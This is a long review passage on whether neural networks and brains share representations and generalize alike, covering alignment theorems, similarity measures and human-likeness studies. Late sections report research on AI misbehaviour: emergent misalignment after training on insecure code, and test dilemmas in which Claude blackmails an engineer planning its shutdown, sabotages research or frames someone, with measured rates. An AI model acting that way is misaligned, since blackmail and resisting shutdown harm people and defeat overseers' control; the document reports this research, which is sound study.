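The zippering theorem assumes much less initial agreement between networks. If two minimal networks are weakly aligned at their last layer, they are strongly aligned at every earlier layer, apart from some exceptional cases. Roughly, a network is minimal if each unit affects the next layer in a way that no other unit in its layer could.

The proof works backwards from the last layer, which is a weighted sum of kinked functions, one for each unit in the layer before it. Because the two networks' last layers match, the two sums must have the same kinks. Each kink belongs to one unit, so the units must match too. The same reasoning then applies one layer back.

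Among the exceptions are networks that use softplus, a smooth version of ReLU, σ(t) = log(1 + eᵗ). For any number η, if κ = σ(η), then

σ(η − σ(t)) + σ(η − σ(κ − t)) = κ.

One network can compute the first term, and another can compute the second and subtract it from κ. They get the same answer through different intermediate units. Yamins and Nayebi report that ChatGPT-5.5-Pro spent several hours finding this example. The example requires one weight to be exactly −1 and others to be exactly 0, so a network with randomly drawn weights has no chance of meeting these conditions.

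But training doesn't draw weights at random, and most weights in a brain are exactly zero because most pairs of neurons have no connection. Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect learning to favour the exceptions, though they leave the question open.

Small errors are a more practical problem. In the approximate version,

share of matched units ≥ 1 − e²P² / ((1 − θ)²d),

where e is the mismatch at the last layer and θ is how close a match has to be, with 1 meaning an exact copy. P is the product, over the layers in between, of the most that an error can grow from one layer to the one before it. Suppose that e is 0.1, θ is 0.9, each layer has 1,000 units, and errors can double at each step. One layer back, at least 99.6% of the units match. Four layers back, the guarantee is 74%, and five layers back there is none. These numbers are invented, and the true growth factors could be smaller,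 but GPT-2 XL has 48 layers.

### Cortex and transformer

The theorems make several assumptions, and neither a language model nor a cortex clearly meets them all.

| Assumption | In a language model | In a cortex |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal network | Plausible if extra units keep improving predictions, but nobody has measured it | Saving energy would favour it, but neighbouring neurons often respond alike |
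| Comparable design | Attention and residual connections | Feedback loops and spiking neurons |
| Same hard task | Predicting the next token, then whatever further training rewards | Following speech, talking, acting on what one hears |
| Agreement on all the task's inputs | Researchers can run the model on any text | Researchers have noisy recordings for a few hundred sentences or some hours of stories |

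The design matters because the proofs depend on finding the same kind of mark in both networks. Yamins and Nayebi do extend their results to transformers, where attention heads fetch information from other words and small networks called MLPs process it. Both add their results to a running total, the residual stream. The theory implies that MLP units should match one to one, and that attention heads should match in which words they draw on and what they output. It implies only weak alignment in the residual stream, where brain studies usually take a model's activations from.

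These results compare one transformer with another. Extending them to a brain would require finding out what in the cortex, if anything, corresponds to an attention head. Yamins and Nayebi call the relationship between transformers and neuroscience an open question.

The assumption of a shared task is at least as much of a problem. Zippering requires two networks' outputs to match on every input, but networks with equal accuracy can easily make different mistakes. It also isn't clear which of a listener's responses to compare with a language model's last layer, since people don't produce a probability for every possible next word. Cao and Yamins suggest that the better a model predicts the brain on a hard problem, the more likely the two are to have similar tasks and constraints. That's reasonable, but if the match is the evidence for similar tasks and constraints, they can't also serve as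 independent evidence of what the match means.

There is also reason to think the exact theorem doesn't apply. Its proof matches the weights as well as the units. If the match went back to the first layer, the two networks would normally be the same network with its units reordered and rescaled. Nobody thinks this is true of a brain and a language model. It isn't even true of Thobani and colleagues' copies of one vision network, trained from different starting points, since matching them unit by unit worked less well than linear regression. The argument therefore depends on the approximate versions of the theorem, and nobody has worked out their constants.

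### Inputs outside the task

The equalities in the theorems apply only to the task's inputs. In the exact case, if the match reaches the first layer and the inputs vary in every direction, the weights agree, so the networks agree on every possible input. But if the top left pixel is black in every image, for example, the networks can give that pixel different weights and respond differently to an image where it's white.

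No similar conclusion follows when two networks match only approximately. Their mismatch is averaged over the task's inputs, so it can be tiny even if the networks differ greatly on other inputs. Trained networks do differ in this way, since they usually can't recognize each other's metamers, which are inputs constructed to produce the same internal responses in a network as a natural input.

Yamins and Nayebi also give an example of two units whose difference ReLU hides. Suppose one unit computes x before ReLU, and another computes x when x is at least −1 but 2x + 1 when x is lower. The two values differ only when both are negative, where ReLU outputs zero for both, so later layers receive the same input from either unit. If further training adds 3 to both values before ReLU, then at x = −2 the first unit outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. The theorem's conditions exclude such pairs, but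 the example shows that identical behaviour doesn't guarantee identical responses to further training.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Contravariance concerns systems that do the same task. In 2024, Huh and coworkers proposed a bolder idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, about systems that do different tasks. It holds that images and text are like different shadows of the same world, and that as networks grow and improve, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of that world, regardless of their design and of which kind of data they learn from.

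*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the reasons to expect different networks to reach the same solution. Fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, which is close to contravariance. Deep networks also tend to find simple solutions, and more so as they grow, which narrows the options further. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) suggests, more modestly, that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever generates their observations, which would not show that there is a single underlying reality.

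The evidence for convergence is that bigger and better models tend to get higher similarity scores with each other. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found two ways for these scores to rise without convergence. One is an increase in width, the number of values that represent each stimulus. Centered kernel alignment (CKA), a common measure that works much like RSA, gives a positive score even to unrelated systems. If both systems are pure noise, equally strong in all directions, the score is roughly d/(n + d) for width d and n stimuli. With 1,000 stimuli, the score is 0.09 when d is 100 and 0.5 when d is 1,000. Real activations vary in fewer directions, so the effect is smaller, but it still grows with width.

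The other is depth, because researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the second and report the best score. Two 12-layer models give 144 chances of a high score, and two 48-layer models give 2,304.

To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the stimuli in one model, so that its activity for one picture was matched with the other model's activity for a different one. Any remaining similarity was due to chance. They repeated this many times and used a high value from the resulting similarity scores as the new zero. When the original analysis had picked the best pair of layers, they also picked the best pair from the shuffled data.

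After this correction, most of the convergence in overall geometry disappeared. The models still became more alike in which items were closest to each other, but not in how close those items were. For example, two models may both have "dog" as the nearest neighbour of "cat", though the distance is twice as large in one as in the other.

Whether different networks converge on the same representation remains unsettled. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for taking the maximum over layers can itself remove the trend towards convergence, so they consider convergence in overall geometry an open question. They also note that the original evidence came from overlap between neighbours, a much weaker criterion than the convergence Huh and coworkers proposed. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the measures differ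 in what they compare, as well as in whether they cover near neighbours or the whole space. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence overwhelming, including convergence with the human brain, but finds no consensus on what the representations are converging towards.

If networks converge only on which items are neighbours, the hypothesis supports a weaker claim about brains than a good RSA score does. A model could agree with a person that cats are more like dogs than like banks, yet have a quite different geometry and reach that judgement by a different process.

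### Do better models match brains better?

López-Cardona and colleagues predicted that if models and brains both approach the same representation of the world, better models should match brains more closely. They reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that the evidence supports this prediction, but some of the studies conflict with it. When Lin and coworkers compared trained models with untrained ones of the same size, the advantage of larger models in matching brains shrank or reversed. Training models to follow instructions improved the match by 6% on average in one study, but made no significant difference in another that controlled for model size.

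*Alignment between Brains and AI* reports the largest test of whether better-performing models are more like brains. Across 36 language models, those with higher scores on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests tended to match fMRI data from people looking at photos more closely, with a correlation of 0.89. Across 594 vision models, the correlation between this match and accuracy on ImageNet was 0.53. The researchers argue that training for performance naturally makes models more like brains.

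The researchers measured the match with CKA, which tends to favour wider models. Their language models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and bigger models are usually wider and better at the tests. The results were also almost the same for every participant, with correlations between participants of 0.997 to 1.000 for language models. The researchers take this as a sign of universal principles, but the same would happen if the scores mainly reflected a property of the models, such as their width.

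Width can't fully explain the link between test performance and the match. Further training doesn't normally change a model's width, but a further-trained version of Llama 3.1 8B did better than the original on both the tests and the match, and a further-trained version of Gemma 2 9B did worse on both. Two cases are too few to settle the matter, but the researchers could apply Gröger and colleagues' correction to all 630 models.

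They also found that, during training, the match improved before performance did, and they suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater ability. The order alone isn't much evidence of this, because one change can come before another without being necessary for it. We would also expect this order if models learn the most common regularities first and those regularities produce the match.

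### The world, or what people write about it

Different networks can reach the same solution because they learn about the same world. For example, a vision model and a language model may both learn that kitchens contain stoves. This kind of convergence is good evidence that the networks learned the same statistics, but only weak evidence that they share a mechanism, because a system can learn such facts by any method that works.

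A language model learns from people as well as the world. People seldom mention what everyone expects, so they write about black sheep disproportionately often. A model that predicts such text well has to learn what people find worth mentioning. This lends some support to the forum commenter's view that a network trained on the output of brains comes to copy those brains.

A model can produce the same output as people without using the same process. Sailors could predict tides from the moon long before anyone could explain them. The contravariance principle suggests, however, that predicting everything people write is so hard that only something like human thought could do it well. This is perhaps the best argument for a shared mechanism, but it works only if thinking like a person is also the most efficient way for a transformer to predict text. A transformer can draw on the exact text of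 thousands of earlier words at once, while people usually forget the wording of a sentence soon after hearing it. Because their resources are so different, their most efficient solutions may differ too.

Shared statistics and shared mechanism overlap, because the statistics dictate part of the computation. Any system that reliably continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" has to connect the verb to "keys" and ignore "cabinet". If a model and a listener both do this, they share a step, at least at that level of description. But they may carry it out differently. A ten-second pause before the verb would make the sentence harder for a listener, who has to keep the subject in mind, but not for a model that receives the same tokens either way. A finding about people is likely to carry over to a model if it depends only on the step that English requires, and less likely if it depends on how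 people hold the subject in memory.

A further problem is that contravariance concerns the solutions networks reach, not how they learn them. If a task allows only one solution, every learner that succeeds will end up with it, whatever its learning rule. So the more inevitable the convergence, the less we can infer from a match about how either system learned.

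## Whether similar representations generalize alike

A match between a model and a brain might show what each would learn next, even if it can't show how either of them learned. If a person and a model represent a lesson alike, they may draw the same conclusions from it, and findings about how people learn would then have a good chance of applying to the model. This is provably true for one simple kind of learner, but the proof requires a stricter kind of similarity than most brain studies test.

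### When the same geometry gives the same conclusions

Consider a learner that never changes its representations. It turns every stimulus into a fixed list of numbers, and it learns a new task only by fitting a ridge regression from those numbers to the right answers. An encoding model works the same way, with brain responses in place of answers. In the form that *Provably Strict Generalisation Benefit for Invariance in Kernel Methods* (2021) gives, the learner's prediction for a new stimulus x is

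prediction = k(x, X) (K + λI)⁻¹ y.

Here X stands for the training stimuli, y for their answers and λ for the strength of the ridge penalty. K is a table of the dot products between every pair of training stimuli, and k(x, X) lists the dot products between the new stimulus and each training one. (To get the dot product of two lists, multiply the numbers in matching places and add up the results.)

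The units enter this formula only through the dot products. Two learners with the same dot products for every stimulus, old and new, will therefore make the same predictions after the same lesson. Rotating a system's activity doesn't change the dot products, so it can't affect what the system learns. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* points out that shifting all the activity by a constant doesn't matter either if the regression includes an intercept. Two learners that use an intercept would thus generalize alike if the distances between all possible stimuli were the same in both.

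An encoding model can get a perfect score without any of this. Consider a system with two units, one that tracks whether an image contains a cat's outline and one that tracks whether it contains fur. A photo of a cat gives (1, 1). From this one photo, the system learns to rate the answer "cat" as 1. It then has to rate a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, which gives (1, 0). A second, "stretched" system has the same two units, but its outline unit varies three times as much. The ridge penalty is tiny, so each system learns the smallest weights that fit the photo.

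| | Plain system | Stretched system |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of a cat, with answer 1 | (1, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Smallest weights that fit | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.3, 0.1) |
| Cat's outline, elephant skin | (1, 0) | (3, 0) |
| Prediction | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Each system's activity perfectly predicts the other's, because converting between them only requires multiplying or dividing one unit's activity by three. But after the same lesson, the plain system is undecided about the odd cat (a prediction of 1/2 in the formula), while the stretched system is nearly sure (9/10). People tend to go by shape, so the stretched system is more humanlike, but an encoding model couldn't distinguish the two.

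Testing the systems on what they already know might not reveal the difference either. If the stretched system had the weights (1/6, 1/2), it would give the same answer as the plain one for every possible image. Their answers would differ only when each had to learn something new from a few examples.

Two representations can carry the same information about the input and still lead a learner to different conclusions from one photo. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* shows that such representations are equivalent for every task that depends on the input, but this result concerns what someone could extract from them. If both systems are given a second example, a fur coat with the answer 0, they agree that the odd cat is a cat, with a score of 1. The geometry determines how a learner guesses while the examples still fit more than one answer.

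*Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression* (2020) describes this more generally. The typical error of such a learner depends on the number of examples, how much the representation varies in each direction, and how well the task lines up with the directions that vary most. The learner picks up those directions first as examples accumulate. Stretching the outline unit made outline one of them.

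Real systems match only approximately, so it matters where they match. CKA, for example, in effect averages over many possible tasks, so two systems with a high score can still disagree badly on one of them. It also compares the systems' linear readouts only on the stimuli used to fit them, so it doesn't test generalization.

Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, worked out which mismatches do the most harm. They imagined a student that uses the formula above with a slightly different table of similarities from its teacher's. In their simplest case there are two old examples and one new one, and

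prediction = c_new (y₁ + y₂) / (v + c_old),

where c_new is the similarity of the new example to each old one, c_old is the similarity of the old ones to each other, and v is each example's similarity to itself. Take v = 1, c_old = 0.5, c_new = 0.6 and both answers equal to 1, so that the teacher predicts 0.8. If the student's c_new is too high by 0.1, it predicts 0.93. If its c_old is too high by 0.1, it predicts 0.75, which is much closer.

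How a system generalizes depends most on how it relates unfamiliar things to familiar ones, but brain studies seldom measure this because they mostly use ordinary sentences and photos. Metamers, images that a network treats as, for example, a dog but people see as noise, suggest that models and people differ most on unfamiliar inputs.

### Learners that change their representations

None of this covers a learner that changes its representations as it learns. *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* (2024) describes regression on fixed features as a rare case in which researchers can calculate what a learner will prefer. Ordinary training adjusts the weights in every layer of a language model, which changes the activations that the regression would treat as fixed. People's brains also change as they learn.

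Even one training step that changes a network's features can change how it generalizes. *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) studies networks whose layers only multiply and add, and compares ridge regression on the original features with regression on the features after a single training step. The step changed how the error depends on the ridge penalty. When the penalty was small, the step made predictions more accurate on average across datasets but more sensitive to the particular examples in each one. Two systems that start with the same geometry but update their features by different rules could therefore generalize differently after a single step. The formula might still be a good approximation if a model's features hardly change during a short course of training, but researchers would have to check that for both the model and the person.

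The reverse inference, from similar behaviour to similar representations, also has problems. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, analysed networks with two layers of weights, W₁ and W₂, that compute W₂W₁x from an input x. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for any invertible matrix Q, can change the hidden activity but leaves the output the same for every input. They used this freedom to make a plot of the hidden activity for a set of items form the outline of an elephant, without changing the network's answers. They also made the hidden activity of a nonlinear network that reads handwritten digits look like a picture of two elephants, without changing its labels for the training images.

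Braun and colleagues then used linear regression to predict one network's hidden activity from another's, as an encoding model does for a brain. The scores depended mainly on whether each network's hidden layer kept or discarded information that the task doesn't need. A network that keeps this information can predict one that discards it, but not the other way round. Whether the two networks computed the same function affected the scores only slightly on average. This weakens the case for reading a high brain score as a sign of shared function, because a language model's layers carry a great deal of information that any one brain area may not need.

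Braun and colleagues also found that, in their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights forces a network into a representation that reflects the task, while good performance on new data does not. The solutions that suffer least from such noise all share one geometry, which the training data determine. Since synapses are noisy, brains could converge on similar representations for this reason, and models could too if their training favours small weights. Braun and colleagues treat this as a bias that some systems have, which researchers would need to demonstrate in each case.

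According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), one generally can't expect measures of representational similarity to correlate with measures of behavioural similarity. It is safer to infer that if two networks behave very differently, and their last layers can't explain the difference, their representations must differ somewhere. So behaviour unlike a person's is stronger evidence against a deep match with people than a measured match is for human-like behaviour.

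### More human-like representations and better performance

Theory allows that similar representations may help in practice, and researchers have tested whether they do. Most measured similarity to people's judgements, such as how alike two pictures are, rather than to brain recordings. Their results are still relevant because judgements are more direct evidence of the geometry people use when they generalize.

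Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, started from a thought experiment. A teacher sees a new object and describes it to a student through comparisons, such as "it is more like the cat than the car". The student interprets each comparison in its own representation, where a share ε of them come out the other way round. Each comparison then conveys

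1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂ (1 − ε)

bits of useful information. That is 0.53 bits if ε is 0.1, 0.12 bits if it is 0.3, and nothing if it is 0.5. But it is 0.53 again if ε is 0.9, because a student who is nearly always wrong can reverse every answer. Sucholutsky and Griffiths therefore predicted a U-shaped curve, in which models that are very like people or very unlike them learn from a few examples better than models in between.

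They tested 491 vision models against more than 425,000 similarity judgements from 1,200 people. They froze each model's features and trained small classifiers on them, with between 1 and 80 examples of each kind of object. The most human-like models did far better than the rest at every number of examples, and the least human-like models tended to beat the middling ones. The pattern was the same for unusual test images. The table gives average accuracy for groups of five models, ranked by how well their similarities correlate with people's:

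| Test images | Most human-like | Middling | Least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photos that fool most networks | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and other renditions | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These are the extremes, and the relation across all 491 models is much weaker. After correcting for accuracy on ordinary photos, a model's accuracy on these images correlated at 0.11 to 0.24 with its squared distance from average human-likeness. Human-likeness predicted about 20% of the variance in how well models learned from a single example.

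The thought experiment also probably doesn't explain the left side of the U. A model whose representation was unrelated to people's would agree with them on half the comparisons, which is the worst case in the theory. To do well by being unlike people, it would have to disagree with them on most comparisons. Sucholutsky and Griffiths placed the bottom of their U at the average of the models they tested, not at 50% agreement. They also found that one family, the BEiT models, learns well from few examples even though its representations are very unlike people's. Models like these may learn well for reasons unrelated to their similarity to people.

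The evidence on the other side of the U is also correlational. For example, training first on a larger image collection raised both human-likeness and few-shot learning. Human-likeness was a weaker predictor for pictures of clothing than for everyday objects, and weaker still for handwritten digits. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often sufficient, but not necessary, for good generalization, and that it predicts best when researchers measure it on stimuli like those they care about.

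Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, made models more human-like and then looked at what changed:

1. They took a large vision model and fitted a linear map to its features, so that it would pick the same odd one out of three objects as people do. It agreed with people 61.7% of the time, against a ceiling of 66.7%.
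2. They used the adjusted model to sort a large photo collection into clusters, and built sets of three photos with two from one cluster and one from another.
3. They had the adjusted model judge the similarities within each set.
4. They trained other vision models to reproduce those judgements, with a penalty for moving too far from their original weights.

Before this training, the models were worst at broad distinctions. One placed lizards near some plants and fruits, apparently because of their colour, texture or background. On new judgements from 473 people, the models picked the same odd one out as the majority in 36% to 57% of cases that involved broadly different categories (guessing would give 33%). After the training, they agreed with the majority in 66% to 69% of these cases, while a typical person agrees with the majority of everyone else in 62%. The trained models were also less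 certain about the cases that people took longer to decide.

The adjusted models also did better in 32 of 40 comparisons when given one labelled example of each category, and one model's accuracy on pet breeds rose 2.7-fold. Accuracy on photos that fool most networks rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of the gain may come from copying a large, capable model, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths found that such copying tends to make models both more human-like and better at few-shot learning. Still, these results are better evidence than a correlation across existing models.

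The method also shows how little an encoding model constrains generalization. The adjustment in step 1 is a linear map, like the stretching of the cat's outline. If the map is invertible, an encoding model without a penalty would predict the brain equally well before and after the adjustment.

Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as picking up illegal items at the post office, and asked people how moral each action was and how similar the actions were to each other. They then took the similarities between the actions from 20 language models and gave each model's set to a simple learner as its fixed table K. At every step, the learner chose one of ten available actions and received a reward close to that action's moral rating. It had 1,000 steps to learn about 25 of the actions, and then chose among the other 25 without further feedback.

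Learners whose similarity table was closer to people's earned more reward and chose fewer actions that people had rated as immoral, while learning and afterwards. As the theory predicted, similarity between old and new actions mattered more than similarity among the old ones. The result held for nine of ten human values, including fairness and honesty. The exception was an action's difficulty, where a more human-like table made no significant difference on the new actions. In a control experiment that rewarded longer descriptions, the human table wasn't the best choice.

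A model's similarities can therefore help a learner guess what people approve of. But the learner here was a small regression trained on a table of those similarities, and the language models did no learning. A large model that changed its own features while it learned might do better or worse. The regression also aimed at approval only because the researchers rewarded it for that, so the result gives no reason to think that shared representations lead to shared values.

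### Do models make people's mistakes?

All these tests measure success by correct answers or rewards. A model that generalizes better doesn't necessarily generalize as people do, since people make mistakes, and a model can avoid them or make different ones.

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks*, tested how well neural networks' representations predict human generalization. In one task, 91 people gave gifts to two cartoon dinosaurs with opposite tastes and learned from feedback what each one liked, such as metal things. In the other, 82 people chose between two pictures to collect points. No picture appeared twice, so after the first few choices, participants had to generalize from earlier pictures. For each of 86 neural networks, the researchers froze the features, fitted a linear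 readout to the pictures a participant had already seen, and used it to predict the participant's next choice.

This is close to the simple learner in the theory, and all but one of the networks predicted people's choices better than chance. The best were versions of CLIP, a model that learns to match pictures with captions. In the gift task, 16 networks predicted people's choices better than the features that defined the right answers did, so those networks captured something about people's mistakes. This is perhaps the best evidence that some models' representations support human-like generalization, though the rules were simple and the networks supplied only the features, while people did the learning.

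The researchers also tried models that others had deliberately made more human-like. Two of the three methods improved average accuracy in the tasks, but none consistently improved the prediction of people's choices, so being human-like in one respect evidently doesn't make a network human-like in another. The methods included the neural harmonizer, which had made networks better at predicting monkeys' IT neurons, and an earlier version of Muttenthaler and colleagues' adjustment, which had an advantage because it had learned from human judgements of the same collection of pictures. The more a network relied on the same pixels as the ClickMe players, the worse it tended to predict people's choices, with a correlation of −0.48.

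Demircan and colleagues didn't record brain activity. Ahlert, Klein and colleagues (2024), in *How Aligned are Different Alignment Metrics?*, come closest to testing whether a good brain score predicts human-like errors. They used Brain-Score's results, which include how well each network predicts activity in several visual areas and behavioural measures such as whether it misclassifies the same distorted photos as people. If networks with more brain-like activity made more human-like errors, the two kinds of score would rank networks similarly. But the correlations between them were low and sometimes negative. Across 80 networks and 69 measures of every kind, the average correlation was 0.198. The two networks with the best overall scores ranked only 71st and 75th on the neural measures.

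Some of the disagreement must come from noise, and a small spread in neural scores makes any ranking by them unreliable. But if the neural scores can't separate networks that behave differently, we can't use them to predict which network will make the mistakes humans make. The result also covers only vision.

Adversarial training makes a network's metamers easier for people to recognize, but it does not seem to make the network more brain-like in general. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared the decisions that could be read out from nine adversarially trained networks with those from monkeys' V4 and IT cortex, image by image. Adversarial training had made the networks' decisions less like those of ordinary networks, but no more like the monkeys'.

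Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, compared people and networks on newly generated images. They took two adversarially trained networks and two labels, such as lion and race car, and searched the output of an image generator for a picture that one network confidently classified as a lion and the other as a race car. They made 1,008 such pictures with four networks, and ten people chose between the two labels for each picture. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's choice about 86% of the time, while each network predicted it about half the time, which is chance level.

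The coin-toss result is weaker evidence against the networks than it sounds, because the researchers kept only pictures to which the two networks being compared gave opposite labels. A person's choice therefore always matched exactly one of the two, and the average over the four networks had to be about 50%. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people far more often than the others, but it didn't. A better measure of the gap comes from 17 other robust networks that had no part in making the pictures. Their labels matched a given person's 67.3% of the time, while two people's labels matched 81.3% of the time. So these networks share a good deal with people on strange images, but clearly less than people share with each other.

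How closely networks' mistakes resemble people's also depends on how distorted the images are. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, graded 65 kinds and levels of distortion, such as blur or low contrast, by how much each lowered people's accuracy compared with clear photos. They then compared people's mistakes with those of networks. Networks trained on pictures with text were the most consistently human-like. Whether convolutional networks or vision transformers were more human-like depended on whether the distortion was mild or severe, but the abstract and the introduction are inconsistent about which type did better where. People agreed with each other about which pictures were hard more than the networks agreed with people, although for mild distortions several networks came close to people in which wrong label they gave.

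If the type of network that is most human-like on slightly blurred photos isn't the most human-like on badly blurred ones, a brain score from clear photos is probably a poor guide to how human-like a network is on either. Merlin and Toneva found that language models do worse on language tests after losing their match with the brain. Those tests measure whether a model's answers are right, so the finding doesn't show that models that match the brain make the same errors as people.

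Demircan and colleagues suggest repeating their learning tasks in a brain scanner. Using the same people and pictures, researchers could then check whether the networks that best predict someone's brain activity also best predict what that person concludes from a few examples.

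## Human findings tested directly in language models

Researchers can test whether a human finding holds in a language model by giving the model the same kind of task or training that produced the finding in people, rather than inferring the answer from brain scores. Several groups have done so, and their results also show whether a good brain score would have led to the right prediction.

### Does training spread?

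People who practise remembering lists of numbers get better at it. Companies sell such exercises by promising that they also improve attention, reasoning and schoolwork. Psychologists call improvement on tasks like the practised one near transfer, and improvement on very different tasks far transfer.

*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) pooled earlier meta-analyses and found that training improved performance on similar tasks (near transfer) but did little for different ones (far transfer). *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed* (Aksayli, Sala and Gobet, 2019) combined 50 studies of a commercial programme that trains working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, and found far-transfer effects consistently close to zero. In pooled trials with older adults, training raised scores by about 0.88 standard deviations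 on the practised tasks, 0.27 on similar ones and 0.12 on different ones. Better-designed trials, in which the comparison group also does some activity, tend to find smaller effects. Sala and colleagues add that a small trial with a significant result has a good chance of being a false positive, so some of the early enthusiasm was probably misplaced.

In 2025, Betley and coworkers reported that narrow training can have broad effects on language models. They trained models further on examples of code with security holes that the assistant didn't mention to the user. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. Someone who thought that language models learn as people do might have expected narrower effects.

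In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) describe the spread of misalignment after narrow training as broad but uneven, since a model may answer one unrelated question badly and another well. The model's activations for a question before the training helped to predict how well it would answer afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for the training examples and for unrelated questions in similar directions, which plausibly explains how the misalignment spreads.

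The insecure code result doesn't contradict the research on people, because memory exercises target an ability, while the insecure code changed how the models tended to behave. A closer human parallel would be someone who cuts corners at work becoming dishonest at home, which trials of memory training don't test. But a rule that narrow training has only narrow effects would still have led to wrong predictions about these models.

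Broad effects aren't guaranteed either, as Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, found when it tried to train misbehaviour out of them. Its researchers used fictional dilemmas in which Claude could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing a person for a crime. In one, Claude learns that an engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 different extra training and then ran this test:

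| Extra training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Refusing to misbehave in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with Claude also explaining its values | 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same, with explanations | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user has the problem and Claude only gives advice, so the training looks much less like the test. It worked as well as the closest match, which used 28 times as much text. Similarity between training and test matters more in people. In *Working memory training in typically developing children*, Sala and Gobet found that children's gains on other memory tasks were proportional to those tasks' similarity to the training.

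The content of the advice mattered more than how closely it resembled the test. Claude wrote the advice by drafting a response and then rewriting it to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, nearly as high as with no extra training. They conclude that teaching a model why an action is right often works better than showing it the action alone. They also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. None of these were written to resemble the test, but the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

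Training on dilemmas similar to those in the test lowered the misbehaviour rate on that test but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider this risky because the training makes the test less able to reveal a problem that is still there.

Other reports from 2026 differ on how well alignment training generalizes. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that AI agents working as alignment researchers found training methods that reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and flattery. They also report that the best of these methods worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. But Lindsey (2026), writing for another Anthropic team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly"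 and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Training in models can therefore spread much further than memory training does in people, or hardly at all, and researchers have to test it to find out which. The misbehaviour rates of Kutasov and colleagues' copies of Sonnet 4 ranged from 22% to about 1%. A brain score would not have helped predict this difference. The copies started from the same model and shared nearly all of its knowledge of English, so they would presumably have predicted a reader's brain responses about equally well.

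### Is there a critical period for language?

People who start a second language as adults usually end up less proficient than those who start as young children. Adults who emigrate seldom forget their first language, but children who lose contact with theirs can lose it completely. Some people who had lived in Korea for up to eight years before French families adopted them couldn't recognize Korean as adults. Researchers call these critical-period effects, and disagree about whether the maturing brain causes them or whether learning one language makes any learner less able to change.

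Constantinescu, Pimentel and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Critical Period Effects in Language Acquisition through Neural Language Models*, tested this by training GPT-2 and RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, from scratch. Each model read 600 million tokens of one language and 600 million of another, six times over. One language was always English, and the other was German or Finnish. The researchers kept the amount of text the same and varied the order:

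| Order of training | A person it resembles | Second language | First language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both languages mixed from the start | Bilingual from birth | No better than with a late start | Learned as well as the second |
| One language, then only the other | Emigrant who loses contact with home | As good as with an early start, or better | Almost entirely forgotten |
| One language, then both mixed | Emigrant who still speaks the first language | Better or worse than with the other late start, depending on the model | Kept |
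| One language, then the other, with a penalty for changing | Adult with a less changeable brain | Much worse | Partly kept |

The first two rows show the reverse of the human pattern. A late start didn't harm the second language, but learning it erased the first. Training for 48 passes instead of six, which in effect delays the second language, didn't produce a critical period either.

The penalty in the last row is a method called elastic weight consolidation. While the model learns the second language, training minimizes

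L = L(second language) + λ · R,

where L(second language) is the usual prediction error, R grows as the model's weights move away from the values they had after the first language, and λ sets how much that matters. Movement counts for more in the weights that were most important to the first language. With a large λ, the model keeps its first language and barely learns the second, and with a small λ it does the opposite. The researchers set λ so that the model ended up about equally good at both.

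Both critical-period effects appeared together once the models became less able to change. This shows that a loss of plasticity is enough to produce them, although a penalty on change was almost bound to protect the old language at some cost to the new one. Successful learning didn't produce the effects by itself. This result is more informative because it refutes the strong claim that successful learning must produce them. Earlier experiments suggested that it would, but they used tiny networks, and Constantinescu and colleagues think that modern models may have enough spare capacity to avoid settling into their first language.

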